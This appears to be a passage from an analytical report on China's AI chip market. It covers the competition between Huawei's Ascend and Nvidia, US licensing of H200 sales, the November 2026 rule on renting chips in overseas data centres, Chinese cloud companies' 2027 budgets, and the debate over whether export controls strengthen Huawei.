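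Buying from several chipmakers also wastes hardware. A company with 100,000 chips divided equally among five makers can't easily run a training job that needs 30,000, because it has only 20,000 of each kind. In principle it could combine different chips in one job, but the faster ones would wait for the slower ones at every step unless engineers divided the work very carefully. Inference is easier to divide, since each group of chips can serve its own users, but if demand for one model suddenly rises, the chips that can't run it may sit idle.

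The release of DeepSeek's V4 slipped by several months while the team worked with Huawei and Cambricon on extensive changes and rewrites, according to reporting relayed by TrendForce. Such a delay is serious because a model can become outdated within months. The report doesn't separate time spent on Huawei's chips from time spent on Cambricon's, and some of the changes may have improved the model on every chip.

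Porting should get easier. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* said AI coding tools had cut the time it takes to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". The team that post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend used such a tool to rewrite its slowest kernels. If the trend continues, small chipmakers will probably gain the most, because they have the fewest engineers and outside developers.

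### Attempts at common tools

Engineers can avoid repeated work by writing kernels in a language, such as TileLang or Triton, that compilers can translate for several chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, has built a shared software stack called FlagOS around this idea. It includes a library of common operations written in Triton, which chipmakers can connect to their own compilers. As with TileLang, engineers still have to tune the important kernels for each chip.

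In July 2025, the model developer StepFun and a group of chipmakers including Huawei, Biren and Enflame also formed an alliance to adapt models and chips to each other. More than ten chipmakers supported SenseTime's model on the day it was released, which suggests that basic adaptation is now fairly routine, at least for small models with familiar designs.

But their incentives differ. Model labs and small chipmakers would benefit most from a common platform, because it would let customers switch chips easily. Huawei wants customers to leave CUDA but has less reason to make it easy to leave Ascend. So far it has done a good deal to support shared tools such as Triton and vLLM, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has committed tens of thousands of its chips to outside development. This support makes sense while most developers still know Nvidia's software best. Huawei's interest in open tools could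 weaken if CANN became the platform everyone else had to imitate.

### Why cloud companies want alternatives to Huawei

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance sell cloud services, as does Huawei, so a cloud company that runs on Ascend buys its most important component from a competitor. During a shortage, Huawei can decide whether chips go to customers or to its own cloud. It planned to put the 950DT on its own cloud early, for example, although TrendForce reported that DeepSeek was expected to be among the first outside companies to get it.

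A large customer also reveals a lot to its supplier. Huawei's engineers can tune a model much better if they know its design and the load users put on the system, but a cloud company would like to keep that information from a rival. DeepSeek has less to lose because it already publishes its models and much of its software.

Tencent and ByteDance may be no happier to depend on Alibaba's T-Head than on Huawei, which gives independent companies such as Cambricon an opening. A second supplier also helps buyers negotiate prices, which have recently risen for both versions of the Ascend 950.

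The three companies have still ordered Ascend chips in very large numbers, and they reportedly plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Huawei can deliver more chips than any Chinese rival, along with the networks to connect them. Its rivals also depend on much of the same Chinese manufacturing capacity. If CXMT sells more HBM to Cambricon or Alibaba, it has less for Huawei, so splitting orders among suppliers gives buyers more bargaining power but doesn't by itself give China more chips.

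## Export rules, Chinese policy and spending

When domestic chips run short, a Chinese company can import Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad. Both became harder in 2026. The US government began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 in January, but the Chinese government steered companies towards Chinese chips. In November the US government restricted rentals abroad, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance started revising their 2027 budgets.

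### Permission to sell the H200

The H200 performs about 2 PFLOPS at FP8 and reads its memory at 4.8 TB/s, making it twice as fast as an Ascend 950DT in arithmetic and 20% faster in memory access. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites industry analysts who see the Ascend 950 series as roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. That comparison is fair for the 950DT in decode, but the H200 should be much faster in prefill and training.

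American officials used to review applications to sell such chips to China with a "presumption of denial", which meant they would nearly always refuse. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, and a rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption with case-by-case review. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the rule also covers AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

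- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).
- Making chips for China can't use up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that bringing them in for the test would presumably trigger a 25% tariff.
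- The exporter has to describe how the buyer will screen out unauthorized remote users. It also has to list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The volume limit could still let in a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could sell one million to China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so these would provide a million H100-equivalents, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips. But the limit depends on American sales of the same chip, so it stops growing when American customers switch to newer ones.

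The list of remote users is probably the most awkward condition for a Chinese cloud company, which would have to let its supplier tell a foreign government who its customers are.

Huang was in Beijing in May, during Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, but the visit didn't revive Nvidia's business in China. At the end of June, ABC News reported that H200 sales there had stalled, because the Chinese government was by then steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

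### Beijing's preference for Chinese chips

In August 2025, Chinese officials warned companies against buying Nvidia's H20. The next month, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November 2025, the government reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

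Turning down a better chip during a shortage leaves China with less computing power, but there are reasons to do it. Washington could withdraw its permission at any time, as it briefly did with the H20 in 2025, and a lab can't plan a long training run around imports that may stop halfway through. Also, a lab with plenty of H200s has little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software, so it won't find the bugs that Huawei needs to fix.

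He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the advisory firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". But Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China said in the same article that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Several recent smuggling cases also suggest that some buyers want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law.

The policy gives Huawei customers and feedback, but labs that would have preferred the H200 have to work with slower chips and do more debugging. These labs could still use Nvidia's newest chips as long as the chips stayed outside China.

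### How Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips

In a typical arrangement, a company in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips and puts them in its own data centre. A Chinese lab rents the chips and uses them remotely, so they never enter China. Its engineers upload their code and training data, run the job and download the finished model. AsiaOne describes this as a crucial workaround for Chinese developers who wanted to train the most advanced models, and says most of the data centres were in Southeast Asia.

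This was legal because American export rules covered the movement of chips but not their remote use. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decided in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its rules. It confirmed that position in 2014, when few people would have thought of renting a data centre to build a leading AI model.

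Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company is in another country. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't receive Nvidia's advanced chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

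### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS filed a new rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* says the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

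| What a Chinese company wants to do | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Import H200s into China | Supplier needs a licence | No change |
| Own advanced Nvidia chips abroad through a subsidiary | Supplier needs a licence | No change |
| Rent a small amount of computing power abroad | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Rent a significant amount abroad | No licence | Supplier needs a licence, which officials consider case by case |
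| Rent chips abroad to rank products or videos | No licence | No licence for the rental |

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever format gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 16,000 and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 54,000 and about 222 B300s, or roughly three NVL72 racks, reach the threshold.

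That is plenty for experiments but small for training a leading model. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, would be 2.7 times the threshold. V3 took about two months to train on them, so the same run on a cluster just below the threshold would take more than five. Unemployment Labs estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for V4-Pro, or roughly 7 to 11 times the threshold. A run of two or three months on that many chips would take well over a year on a cluster just below the threshold.

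A lab might try to rent a little computing power from each of several data centres, so the rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them over a network. Splitting a training run across sites requires this kind of link, because the chips have to keep combining their gradients. Inference is easier to split, since separate groups of chips can each serve their own users. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference, unless BIS interprets "linked" very broadly.

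The threshold also appears to apply to the total a data centre supplies to all Chinese companies. If so, two customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it, and a data centre's owner would have to track the combined use of all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

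### Existing rentals and exemptions

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". That could be a serious penalty, because a data centre that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose customers to one that can.

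The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre owner bought chips to serve Japanese customers and now wants to rent them to a Chinese lab, the owner needs a licence before going over the threshold. A rule that covered only new exports would miss the many chips already abroad. But Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable", so data centre owners may challenge them.

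Commercial recommendation systems are exempt because the Department of Commerce considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems, and Alibaba, which runs online shops. It also creates an enforcement problem, because the same GPU can rank videos and later train a language model, and the data centre's owner may not easily see the difference.

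A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. The department says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips may end up with someone other than the declared buyer. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor needs one.

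### Politics in Washington

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written.

It also came at a bad time for Nvidia. The week before, Huang had resigned as chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The department was already preparing the rule, though, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. Huang soon returned to his job, and on 1 December lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors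 for about 12 hours. According to Chu, he told them that Nvidia complies with all American export control laws.

Congress has also tried to restrict the rentals by law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, Introl reports. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access, while the November rule relies on the department's existing authority over chip exports. A law would also be harder to undo than a rule. For example, the Biden administration issued worldwide limits on AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce them. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

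### TSMC and Huawei's rivals

The November rule also affects companies that design chips in China and have them made abroad. A factory such as TSMC has to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. When the designer is in China, the rule removes some of the ways to show that a chip is not restricted. TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered those designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne. Those processes are far too old for a competitive AI chip.

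Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so this part of the rule mainly hurts its rivals. Some of their customers may switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. But the rivals will also look for a new manufacturer, and the obvious choice is SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips and has had trouble expanding. Huawei could then have to compete with them for the wafers it needs to fill any new orders.

### The budgets for 2027

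Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one person told Reuters. The company is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. If it loses access to Nvidia's chips altogether, most of the money would go to those suppliers.

| Company | Planned Nvidia spending, 2027 | Amount it may move | Likely Chinese suppliers |
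|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | At least 30 billion yuan | Up to half, or most if it loses all access | Huawei, Enflame |
| Alibaba | More than Tencent outside China | Undecided | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | – | Undecided | Its own chips, Huawei, Cambricon |

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Huawei is expected to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, but much of the money may go to other suppliers. Each company seems to favour a chipmaker it owns or has invested in, perhaps to avoid depending on a competitor in cloud services.

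Chinese suppliers may not be able to deliver what this money would pay for. Half of Tencent's planned spending, about $2.2 billion, would buy 110,000 chips at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. That is about a third of all those Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance would be trying to buy at the same time, and DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000. Tencent would get fewer than 110,000 because some of its money would go to servers and networks, but the combined orders could still easily exceed the supply.

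Even if the chips were available, Tencent would get much less computing power per dollar, but about the same memory bandwidth, at Epoch AI's assumed prices. The loss would therefore be smaller for serving models than for training them.

Companies may also spend less, since they have little reason to build data centres that they can't fill with chips. Three people told Reuters that they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one said Tencent's overall spending would be lower in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 20 gigawatts could power 10 million Ascend chips, nearly seven times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

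Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Chinese executives have an interest in complaining while Washington is still deciding how to enforce the rule. Cutting investment would hurt their companies, so cuts, if they happen, will be better evidence of the rule's effect than the complaints are.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

Smaller companies have fewer alternatives. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, warned that losing access to computing power abroad could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Reuters attributes disruption at both startups to the new restrictions.

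Moonshot's warning gives a rough idea of how much it depends on rentals. If each release needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing else takes much time, doubling the time between releases means losing half of the company's computing power. The real share could be larger or smaller, because Moonshot might release weaker models, find more efficient methods or rent more chips inside China. The warning is also a forecast about losing access completely, which may not happen if Washington grants some licences.

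The link between the rule and Z.AI's delay is harder to judge. The rule had been in force for about a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing rentals can continue until February. Data centre owners may have become cautious before they had to, or Z.AI may have been counting on new capacity that it can no longer get. But large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and the company's move to Chinese chips could also have slowed its work.

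### Do the controls help Huawei?

Huang argues that the United States should protect its security but also "compete" and "maximize our exports". Nvidia would gain if Washington agreed with him, but the market figures fit his account. Huang says Nvidia had 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025, and expects Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% in 2026 while Huawei's rises to about 50%, according to ABC News.

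Sales that Nvidia loses to Huawei matter for two reasons. First, Huawei can spend the extra revenue on new chips and on its suppliers. Half of Tencent's planned Nvidia spending, for example, equals nearly a fifth of the $12 billion that Huawei forecast for its AI chips in 2026. Second, a lab without enough Nvidia chips has to get its models running well on Ascend, and what it learns about the software often helps other labs. DeepSeek's kernels and serving software are the best evidence of this. The company built its reputation on Nvidia hardware, but it now publishes tools that make it easier to switch away from Nvidia and that will still exist if Washington lifts the export controls.

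Chinese state media make a similar argument. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted by Chu, says the restrictions have led Chinese companies to rethink how they run their models. He also says Nvidia will have to ease its restrictions or cut its prices, but Washington sets the restrictions. According to Chu, the chip designer Biren claims its next GPU matches the H200, but customers are still testing it.

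Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can hold a large share of the Chinese market without producing much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is still less than 4% of Nvidia's, and attributes much of the gap to the controls, which limit both the speed of Huawei's chips and the number it can make.

The shortage also weakens the argument about lost customers. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so for now another customer mostly leads to longer waits and higher prices, such as the 60% increase for the 950DT, rather than more chips. Higher prices give Huawei and its suppliers more money to expand, but they still can't buy the ASML machines that export controls keep out of China. For Huawei's profits to help, they would have to fund Chinese alternatives, which may not be ready until after 2030.

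A critic of the controls could answer that 4% of Nvidia's output is still a lot, because Nvidia supplies most of the world and Huawei mainly supplies China. Matching the estimated hardware for V4-Pro would take about 3% of the 950DTs that Huawei is expected to make in 2026, so even a small chip industry could support several large training runs. On this view, the controls can't stop China from building strong models, and their main lasting effect is to give Huawei better software.

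But a lab needs far more computing power than its final training run uses, because it also has to test ideas that may fail, generate text for reinforcement learning and serve its users. Moonshot's warning and Lau's remark both suggest that a shortage of computing power slows Chinese companies without stopping them. Estimates of chip production can't show whether a delay of some months is worth the help to Huawei, because that depends on what one expects to happen in those months.

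### Chips and the machines that make them

Separating the controls on finished chips from those on chipmaking machines and HBM resolves part of the disagreement. Selling H200s to China would take some customers from Huawei but wouldn't help it make more chips. Selling lithography machines would let Huawei's suppliers make more and better chips for its existing customers.

Epoch AI's evidence is strong that the controls on machines and memory limit Huawei, but less decisive on whether to block H200 sales. Huawei's output is low enough that imports would make a big difference. A million H200s would more than double the computing power that Huawei adds in a year. But Huawei could probably still sell everything it makes, so it would lose little revenue at first. It would mainly lose attention from software engineers, because labs with enough H200s would spend less time on Ascend. The case for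 blocking H200s therefore looks fairly strong over the next two or three years and weaker over ten, when better Ascend software and a larger Chinese chip industry could matter more.

Rentals involve a similar trade-off, except that a chip in Malaysia stays outside China, so Washington can cut off access later, as it has now done. Someone who wants to keep Chinese labs dependent on Nvidia could therefore prefer rentals to exports. But a lab can train a model in a few months and keep it permanently, even if Washington later cuts off access.

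### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without the controls. It announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, a year before the United States put it on the Entity List, and the Chinese government was already supporting domestic chipmakers, so some of its progress would have happened anyway. Demand for AI chips also grew enormously during the same years, which would have helped any company that could make them.

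H20 sales are perhaps the closest thing to a test of what Chinese companies would have bought without export controls. When Nvidia could sell the chip, Chinese customers bought nearly the whole supply, even though Huawei's Ascend chips were on sale. This suggests that many buyers choose Huawei only when they can't get Nvidia. But the H20 had fast memory and limited computing power, so its sales don't show how many labs would have kept training on Nvidia's best chips, or how much less they would have invested in Ascend.

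American controls can't be the only reason for Nvidia's losses in 2026, because Washington had approved the sale of the H200 while Beijing was steering buyers away from it. Beijing's actions fit two explanations. Huang's supporters could say that Beijing would never have done this if earlier controls hadn't made American supply look unreliable. Others could say that Beijing always intended to replace Nvidia and was waiting until Huawei's chips were good enough.

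The February 2027 deadline for existing rentals may provide somewhat better evidence. If labs that rented heavily abroad fall behind labs that already used Chinese chips, the rule will probably be part of the reason. But the labs also differ in money, talent and access to Huawei's engineers, so DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, could release their next models a year apart for reasons unrelated to the rule.
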